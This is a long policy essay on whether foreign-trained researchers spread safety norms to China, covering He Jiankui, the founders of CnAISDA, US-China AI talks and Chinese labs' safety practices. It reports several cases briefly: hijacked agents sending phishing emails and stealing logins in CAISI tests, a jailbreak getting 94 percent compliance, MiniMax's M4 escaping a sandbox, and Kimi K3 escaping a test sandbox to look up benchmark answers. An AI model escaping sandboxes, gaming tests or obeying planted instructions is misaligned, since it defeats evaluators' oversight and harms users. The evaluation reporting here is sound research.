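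William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, also tried to slow He Jiankui down. Cohen writes that Hurlbut knew He wanted to carry out the experiment. According to Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*, Hurlbut said that He Jiankui had never told him of any intention to create pregnancies. Stanford's review found that Hurlbut, Porteus and Quake had expressed serious concerns and had taken no part in the research. But they had raised those concerns with He privately, and the public learned of the trial only after a journalist found its entry in a Chinese registry.

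One reading of the case is that He Jiankui brought home the skill he had learned in the United States but not the restraint. William Hurlbut said that American universities train foreign researchers without teaching them much about the ethics of their work. The norm was also less clear than it later seemed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that trials of heritable gene editing "might be permitted" under strict conditions. He Jiankui told the organisers of a conference in Hong Kong that he had met all of those conditions. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, argues that the committee failed to set a clear enough limit. Richard Hynes, one of its members, replies that nothing in its report gave He Jiankui permission.

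On the other reading, he knowingly broke a norm that scientists in both countries held. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for permission to do it. That summer he urged other researchers to go slowly, without mentioning that his own trial was already under way. The hospital later said it suspected someone had forged the signatures on its ethics approval.

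Chinese scientists recognised without American prompting that He Jiankui's experiment was wrong. More than 100 of them signed a declaration that called the research "crazy", and a committee at his university found that he had seriously violated academic ethics. Pei Duanqing, a prominent Chinese stem cell scientist, reportedly criticised the experiment strongly when He told him about it some months before the news broke. Cohen describes the Chinese rules of the time as loosely worded, but official investigators concluded that He had defied government bans. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and since March 2021 Chinese criminal law has prohibited implanting edited human embryos.

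The second reading explains more. He Jiankui could state the norm accurately and had heard it from people he admired. He had even copied its outward forms, with consent documents and an application to an ethics committee. But the committee's chair had once been a director of his company. His American mentors could advise him but no longer had any power over him, and Shenzhen rewarded entrepreneurs for being first.

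A more recent case suggests that local review is still weak. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died in a gene-editing trial in Shanghai, after treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life. The trial's leader, Zilong Qiu, left her death out of a paper in *Nature*, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). The hospital did not need national approval for the trial. Its ethics committee approved the trial despite insufficient safety evidence, as The Straits Times reported in *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). The authorities dismissed Qiu and a colleague in November 2026, about four months after foreign journalists revealed the death. China had introduced stricter rules for such trials in May.

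He Jiankui's case shows that foreign training does not guarantee restraint, but one case cannot show how often it fails. People know about him because he broke the rules, and thousands of other biologists have returned to China and followed them without attracting attention.

### When a norm travels

In both Moldova and the Chinese boardrooms, which country people had lived in mattered more than whether they had lived abroad at all. For AI, the employer may matter even more. Someone who worked at a company that tests its models for dangerous abilities before release has seen the practice, while a doctoral student in the same city may only have read about it. Timing also matters, because few American companies did such testing systematically before about 2023. Researchers who had returned to China by then, such as Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin, could not have learned it as a routine during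 their doctorates.

How much authority a migrant needs to spread a norm depends on what others must do to follow it. Moldovan migrants had only their families' trust, which was enough to change a vote. Company directors could replace executives and set their pay. He Jiankui could ignore Porteus and Mello, although they were far more eminent than he was. Similarly, a returnee who runs an AI laboratory can delay a release until tests are finished, but a junior safety researcher, or a professor like some founders of China's AI safety network, has to persuade someone else to delay it.

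Incentives at home probably matter most. Honest accounts can help a company attract foreign investors, so companies had their own reason to listen to a director who argued for them. He Jiankui stood to gain fame and funding from creating the first gene-edited babies, and very little from waiting. Once Chinese law threatened prison for implanting edited embryos, scientists had a reason to hold back whether or not they had any contact with American ethicists. Returnees are therefore likely to make the most difference where the rules leave a company free to choose and a safety practice costs it little or helps it win customers. They may change very little where a test would delay a profitable release and no regulator requires it.

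## The people who founded China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI models for serious risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in Paris 15 months later. Its most famous founder, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had spent 30 years at American universities, but the dates and the other founders' careers weaken the case that a returnee brought the safety norm home.

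### From scientists' warnings to the launch in Paris

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account of the association's origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. They found that some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles stating that AI should be safe and controllable. The wording is ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that when party leaders used similar phrases, they seemed to mean the state's control over the technology rather than the ability to control a particular model.

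Two documents from 2021 were more specific. Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human beings. He and his co-authors argued that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao had unusual access to power, as the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership group. An expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the technology policy scholar Xue Lan, also published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding, and the regulations that China adopted over the next two years were mainly meant to control what the public saw from recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots.

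The discussion sped up after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and much of it was with foreigners. In May 2023 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement, and other Chinese academics and business leaders also signed it. That October, Yao and Xue co-wrote a paper on extreme risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. They proposed that large technology companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

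Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. He and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first, in October 2023, and signed a joint statement on reducing the risks of frontier AI. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for developers. The signatories this time included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer.

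Governments also met, at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain made frontier risks the main subject and invited China despite considerable controversy. China and 28 other parties signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at the summit, and Singer and colleagues think this gave Chinese experts a model to follow.

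The idea of a Chinese institute came up in public in June 2024, at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. Several Chinese panellists welcomed it in reply to comments by Max Tegmark, an American-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk. In July the Communist Party's leaders made the idea somewhat easier to defend politically by calling for a system to supervise the safety of AI. The call appeared in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years. Sheehan points out that the clause comes just after passages on food, drugs and biosecurity, and that the decision deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. The leaders therefore probably had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, although the official commentary covered jobs, privacy and international relations.

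Several groups then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites as if they already were. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA used when it appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which Yao founded, hosted the event. Fu announced CnAISDA at another side event and in a newspaper article.

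### Where the founders had trained

Sheehan describes Yao's years abroad. Singer and colleagues list the other founders' posts but not their training, though the basic facts of their careers are public.

| | Study and work abroad | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | About 30 years at American universities, until 2004 | Heads Tsinghua's College of AI |
| Xue Lan | About ten years in the United States, until 1996, including a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and a teaching post at George Washington University | Heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance |
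| Ya-Qin Zhang | More than ten years in the United States, until 1999, including a doctorate at George Washington University | Former president of Baidu, now at Tsinghua |
| Fu Ying | A year as a student in Britain, and later postings as ambassador to countries including Australia and Britain | Heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy |
| Zeng Yi | Took his degrees in Beijing | Directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |

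Zhang, who once ran Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, belongs more to the wider circle than to the core group. He and Yao were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the British government commissioned from Bengio, but Singer and colleagues do not list him among the people who built CnAISDA. Of the four they do list, Yao and Xue had long American careers, Fu spent her time abroad mostly as a diplomat, and Zeng trained in China.

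Yao is an unusual returnee because he was born in Shanghai but grew up in Taiwan. He went back to the mainland as a dean at Tsinghua and created the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded some of China's leading AI companies. He has since become one of the bluntest Chinese voices on the dangers of AI. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024.

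Zeng has been just as prominent without having trained abroad. He has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of extinction, served on the UN's advisory body on AI and contributed to Bengio's report. His group in Beijing also appears to test Chinese models for safety. His career suggests that foreign training isn't necessary for taking these risks seriously or for being heard abroad.

Much of the contact between the two sides depends on an organisation, the Beijing-based Concordia AI, rather than on any one scientist. It began convening discussions of AI safety in China, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, was among the writers of Bengio's report. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees. Such visits need people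 who know both countries' debates well, but they do not require anyone to emigrate.

### How the idea reached China

Xue returned to China from America in 1996 and Yao in 2004, when very few American computer scientists worked on how to control advanced AI. Sheehan dates Yao's public references to the subject from around 2020, after he had been in Beijing for 16 years, so he probably became concerned about it there. These dates are evidence against the simplest diaspora explanation, that Yao and Xue learned to worry about AI in America and took the worry home.

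Yao did bring home a reputation from the United States, where his work had won him the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The award put him on equal terms with Hinton and Bengio at meetings. He also has standing with the party, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. A visiting American making the same arguments in Beijing would probably have had less effect, much as foreign directors did less for Chinese companies than Chinese directors who had lived abroad.

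Joint papers and meetings better explain where the ideas came from. The arguments in Gao's 2021 paper were already familiar in the international debate, as Sheehan notes, and anyone could have read them. Chinese interest in having an institute followed the British and American announcements of theirs. Zeng took part in these exchanges as fully as Yao did. Xue also had contacts as dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua where about 80 percent of the students come from outside China.

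The effects of meetings and migration are hard to separate, because organisers tend to invite people they already know. Former professors at American universities were more likely to be invited to the International Dialogues, so their presence doesn't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind. Nobody seems to have checked whether Chinese scientists who attended went on to publish more on safety than similar scientists who did not.

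The state also had its own reasons. Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing the Bletchley declaration let China keep what Sheehan calls its "seat at the proverbial table" without accepting any new requirements. Singer and colleagues likewise think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home was growth. The party may also be afraid of AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that a rogue model that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule, and that Chinese leaders probably expect such a model to come from an American laboratory.

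China would probably have set up a similar body without Yao or Xue. Ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes by the time of the Paris summit, and most had nobody comparable. The founders are more likely to have influenced the Chinese body's focus. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI. A document that CnAISDA presented in Paris a few weeks later proposed early warnings for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

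Officials may have approved that language to please the British and American institutes, since the association's English name puts safety before development and its Chinese name reverses the order. But American policy had already changed, and at the same summit Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A body designed only to please Washington would have had little reason to talk about existential risk, whereas Yao and Zeng had been doing so for some time.

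Singer and colleagues argue from this case that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems without formal international institutions, provided the ideas serve each country's interests. CnAISDA supports this in that no treaty obliged China to create it. But governments still played a large part. Britain organised the summit, insisted on inviting China and set up the institute that Chinese experts wanted to match. The case is therefore better evidence that such ideas can spread without a binding agreement than that they can spread without official diplomacy.

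### What the association does

CnAISDA's website describes it as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies around the world, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, an early analysis from Stanford's DigiChina project. As of mid-2025 it did little else. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it tested models itself, and it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

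China's counterpart is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the government does not have to choose between them. Some members test models for content the authorities dislike and for dangers such as advice on making toxic chemicals, though the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues wonder whether it is there to represent industry.

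Fu said the association had government support, but it is not clear which part of the government gave it. That matters because several ministries compete to regulate AI. The founders had brought China into an international discussion of safety norms, but regulators and companies still decided whether to test.

CnAISDA has continued to host events. Tsinghua University describes one, a workshop on AI safety research that drew more than 70 people, including embassy officials and conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere. The association planned to continue its research on testing frontier models and to promote safety standards.

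*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects several analysts' impressions of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Paul Triolo regards CnAISDA as a milestone in the growth of a larger network whose members increasingly divide the work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, while Xue's institute and Zeng's group define the risks to test for and propose international standards. But the laboratory also develops its own models, and Triolo saw little public evidence that it could legally demand access to a competitor's model before release.

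Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, was less impressed. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" still meant security and information control. He found that the leading laboratories treated safety as compliance with the rules, and that the risk of losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities. The two accounts differ partly because Triolo focused on the institutions that evaluate models and Graylin on the companies that build them. Together they suggest that the founders' concerns have spread much further among China's safety specialists than among its developers.

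The best evidence of influence at the top is that Xi's wording closely matches that of the committee Xue chaired, which wrote in 2021 that AI should always be under human control. Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and again at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the Shanghai remarks "could have been written by me". Xue's committee may well have been the source, since Chinese leaders often take advice from academics. But the party seeks control in most areas and could have chosen the phrase on its own, and a speech does not require companies to run any tests.

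### The official talks with the United States

CnAISDA's founders wanted a way for China to discuss frontier risks with other governments. The most important of those discussions is with the United States, and it has mostly involved other people. The two governments had held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

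Both sides were suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead. In a post that many observers read as a list of conditions, China's state broadcaster asked the Americans to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition and to apply any rules to their own companies first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in development, arguing that China would not pause either.

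Bessent led the preparatory talks in New York in September with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Xinhua, China's official news agency, did not use the term in its announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

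Testing is the most relevant item for CnAISDA's members. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). To do that, Treasury officials and vice premiers would need specialists from places such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its American counterparts, many of whom already know each other from conferences and the International Dialogues. But press coverage of the official talks does not mention CnAISDA, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

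Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In his reported remarks, he did not say whether the round of AI talks due that month had taken place. The military agreement concerns what commanders may delegate to a machine. Yao and Zeng have warned about a different problem, models that act against the wishes of the people who built them.

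## Which safety practices Chinese AI companies have adopted

Yao, Zeng and the other founders of CnAISDA can warn about dangerous models, but companies decide what to test and when to release a model. Chinese developers had built nearly frontier models before most of them published much about safety. They have since adopted a fair number of safety practices, many in the second half of 2026. Most of these either improved the product or were a response to government pressure, and there is hardly any evidence that returnees introduced them.

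### Promises and policies

Z.ai, a Beijing developer then called Zhipu AI, joined Western companies in signing safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish the level of risk at which they would hold back a model. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed similar commitments in China. An industry alliance linked to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, organised the signing. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about their safety measures.

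Companies repeated these promises in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* DeepSeek did not take part. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, though compliance was uneven in other countries too. The signatures are poor evidence that Chinese companies put the commitments into practice, though they strongly suggest the companies knew what foreign developers had promised, which anyone could read online.

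At the same conference, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published test results and a framework for managing frontier risks, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further. The laboratory placed the models it tested in the green and yellow zones. American developers had been publishing comparable frameworks since 2023, so the two organizations had many written examples to work from.

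The table below lists further steps that individual companies took in 2026. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, mention those by Z.ai and ByteDance. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes those by DeepSeek and MiniMax.

| Company | Step | When |
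|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Released its GLM-5.3 model in stages | By September 2026 |
| ByteDance | Created a safety department | By October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Published a policy for assessing severe risks, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models | Around the start of December 2026 |
| MiniMax | Left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model | By early December 2026 |

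MiniMax also reported that in its tests, M4 could break some published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, and could combine several software flaws to escape a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test a model. M4 also managed to attack the company's own systems, which MiniMax then strengthened. Safety researchers ask for this kind of dangerous-capability testing. But MiniMax plans to supply the missing capabilities to a few approved research institutions in China, so it may be protecting a national asset as much as the public.

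DeepSeek calls its document a "systemic risk" policy, the same term the European Union's AI Act uses for the dangers that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce. DeepSeek may have chosen the term for reasons unrelated to the Act, but a company that wants European customers has a motive to write such a policy whether or not any of its staff have lived abroad.

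Companies can keep models closed for reasons other than safety. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons.

### American tests of DeepSeek

Tests by outsiders are better evidence than a company's own policy. The most detailed tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute and part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes CAISI's September 2025 report as the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with American frontier models by a government agency.

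NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and other agencies.

One set of tests involved hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in the simulated environment. Another set used jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared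 with 8 percent for the American models.

DeepSeek was much closer to its rivals in capability. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1. These figures are on different scales, but they suggest that DeepSeek's safeguards lagged behind its models' abilities.

CAISI was not a neutral tester. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. How CAISI runs the models may also matter. In its later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI explains that it ran downloaded copies of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models on its own servers, and that the companies'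 own services might give different results. If it did the same in 2025, its tests would have missed any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app. Such tests would be fair for businesses that run the model themselves, but less so for people who use the app.

CAISI is more credible because it has since reported results that favour DeepSeek. In 2025 it stressed that one American model did the same work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) then found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

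The 2026 evaluation also estimated how far behind DeepSeek was, using a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted its results, then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

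CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, although it looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish. Companies' safety tests of their own models deserve the same caution. CAISI's evaluation did not cover safeguards, so it does not show whether the 94 percent figure has improved.

### How Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking ability

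The clearest case of a Chinese developer giving up some capability for safety is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Moonshot said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company removed hacking material from the model's training text and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot kept the general coding material.

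Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts, so their effect can be measured. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

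The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released version still improved on K3 by about five-sixths as much as the uncut version did, so Moonshot slowed the growth in hacking ability without stopping it. Moonshot wanted to sell a model that was good at programming, and finding flaws to fix takes much the same understanding of code as finding flaws to exploit. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model was also built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts could not have removed whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

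Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the scores fit that aim quite well. K3.1 Pro scored just behind DeepSeek's open model on this test, but would have overtaken it without the cuts.

Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. In July, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That month, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, also accused it of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier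 US models by a wide margin*. In August, K3 escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Beijing was also applying pressure. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, too late to have changed how Moonshot trained the model. But Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that officials had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop releasing weights, so it is unclear how much of this pressure reached Moonshot.

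Nothing in the coverage links the decision to anyone's foreign training, and neither Constantin nor Baptista names the people who made it. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in the United States before such precautions were routine there. The technique was also familiar in China. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying it filtered hate speech, pornography and violence out of its training data. In 2025, OpenAI had removed material on biological weapons from the training data for its own open-weight models and had said so publicly. Someone at Moonshot who had worked in California may still have argued for the cuts, but the company could easily have thought of them without that person.

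The cuts hinder defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers do. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check old software that gets little attention. Kristy Loke and Graylin give an example from 2026, when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for its defence after an incident involving an OpenAI model, because an American model had refused to help.

### Why some practices spread faster than others

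Training on human preferences spread to almost every chatbot developer within a few years, and it began partly as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them on safety teams, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. Chatbot developers use the same idea. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

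1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

the same curve that CAISI uses for exam questions. A lead of 2 points means that about 88 percent of people should prefer A. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

The method can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the chatbot more helpful and pleasant to use, so every company wanted it, and they could learn it from papers. Using it does not require sharing its creators' values. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer can use it to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

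Testing for dangerous capabilities has no such benefit for customers. When Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published none for hacking, resistance to hijacking or refusals, according to the assessment by CAISI, which ran those tests itself.

| Safeguard | Who benefits most | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting hijacking | The customer | No publicly known attack worked |
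| Refusing openly malicious hacking questions | Other people, and the company's reputation | Refused most of them |
| Refusing to build working exploits as an agent | Other people | Did not refuse in any of ten tasks |
| Refusing sensitive questions about biology | Other people | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |

GLM-5.2 did best where a failure would hurt the paying customer. It also refused most of the crude hacking questions, which is easy to arrange and avoids embarrassment. Refusing to build exploits would have cost Z.ai business, because security companies pay for that work. GLM-5.2 is only one model, but a Chinese state-affiliated think tank reported that most of the coding models it evaluated also lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank gave the risk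 of losing control of advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. In May 2026 Concordia AI concluded from its own monitoring of frontier models that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

Several Chinese developers gave Graylin another explanation, that American chip controls leave them too little computing power for testing and that a laboratory short of resources will cut corners. A shortage of computing power probably does limit large studies, but many tests are cheap to run. The British and American testers gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. At the $3.48 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro, a billion tokens would cost about $3,500. Paying experts to design the tests costs far more, and delaying a release might too. Developers who want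 more chips also have an obvious interest in making this argument.

American companies face the same costs, and most of them publish more safety tests than Chinese companies do, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. The Chinese government's early focus on controlling content accounts for some of the difference, because companies assigned their compliance staff to that work. Graylin found that developers already saw the existing rules as a burden. Such a company is unlikely to volunteer for more tests unless a customer, an official or a scandal gives it a reason.

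### Does studying abroad make researchers more concerned?

If migrants carry safety norms, Chinese researchers who have trained abroad should worry more about AI risk than those who have not. Surveys of AI researchers provide little evidence on this. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked authors at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening within about 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

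The striking difference in Grace's survey concerns when people expect powerful AI to arrive, not how dangerous they think it will be. The survey also groups people by where they began their studies, so a student who took a first degree in Beijing and went on to Stanford is counted in the Asian group, along with classmates who never left. A more useful survey would compare three groups with Chinese first degrees: those who stayed in China, those who returned and those who still live abroad. Grace's survey did not, and whether foreign study predicts concern about AI remains an open question.

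Even a clear difference between the groups might reflect selection, because people who already worry about AI may choose to study or work where others share their concern. Surveying the same students before they leave and again some years later would remove much of this bias.

### Sharing safety techniques with a rival

American researchers could help Chinese companies adopt safety practices by explaining how they implement their own, but the same explanation might help a rival build better models.

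In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) decides whether a technique is worth sharing by weighing how much safer it makes a model against how much more capable. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Sheehan would start with ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control, since a disaster in one country could spread to the other. Where technical details are too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing. He would not loosen chip controls in return, because he doubts that a government will do serious safety work as a concession.

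RAND, an American research organisation, was more cautious in January 2025. It supported contact with Chinese experts but thought it safer to discuss topics such as risk management and incident reporting than technical subjects. It gave examples of safety work that could also improve a model. A test of hacking ability can be used to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which examines a network's inner workings, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to companies that are short of chips.

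RAND's main precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental launch. It did not share the technology with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, the Chinese military might use AI in more dangerous settings if it trusted the AI more.

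Sheehan and RAND both favour talks and think the United States could learn from China's experience of regulating AI. They disagree about how well anyone can predict a technique's side effects. Sheehan's figures of 25 and 2 percent are illustrative, and no laboratory can reliably measure such figures before a rival has used the method. RAND also accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques themselves, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up.

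That reply is now weaker for safety techniques, though not for everything else. Companies around the world, including American ones, now run Chinese open-weight models, so poor safeguards in those models can harm people in the United States within days of a release. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggested in July 2026 that neither government would want everyone to have a powerful hacking tool. It favored keeping the chip controls and cooperating on such problems. Graylin likewise expects Chinese officials to respond better to proposals about hackers and biological or chemical attacks than to ones about losing control of AI.

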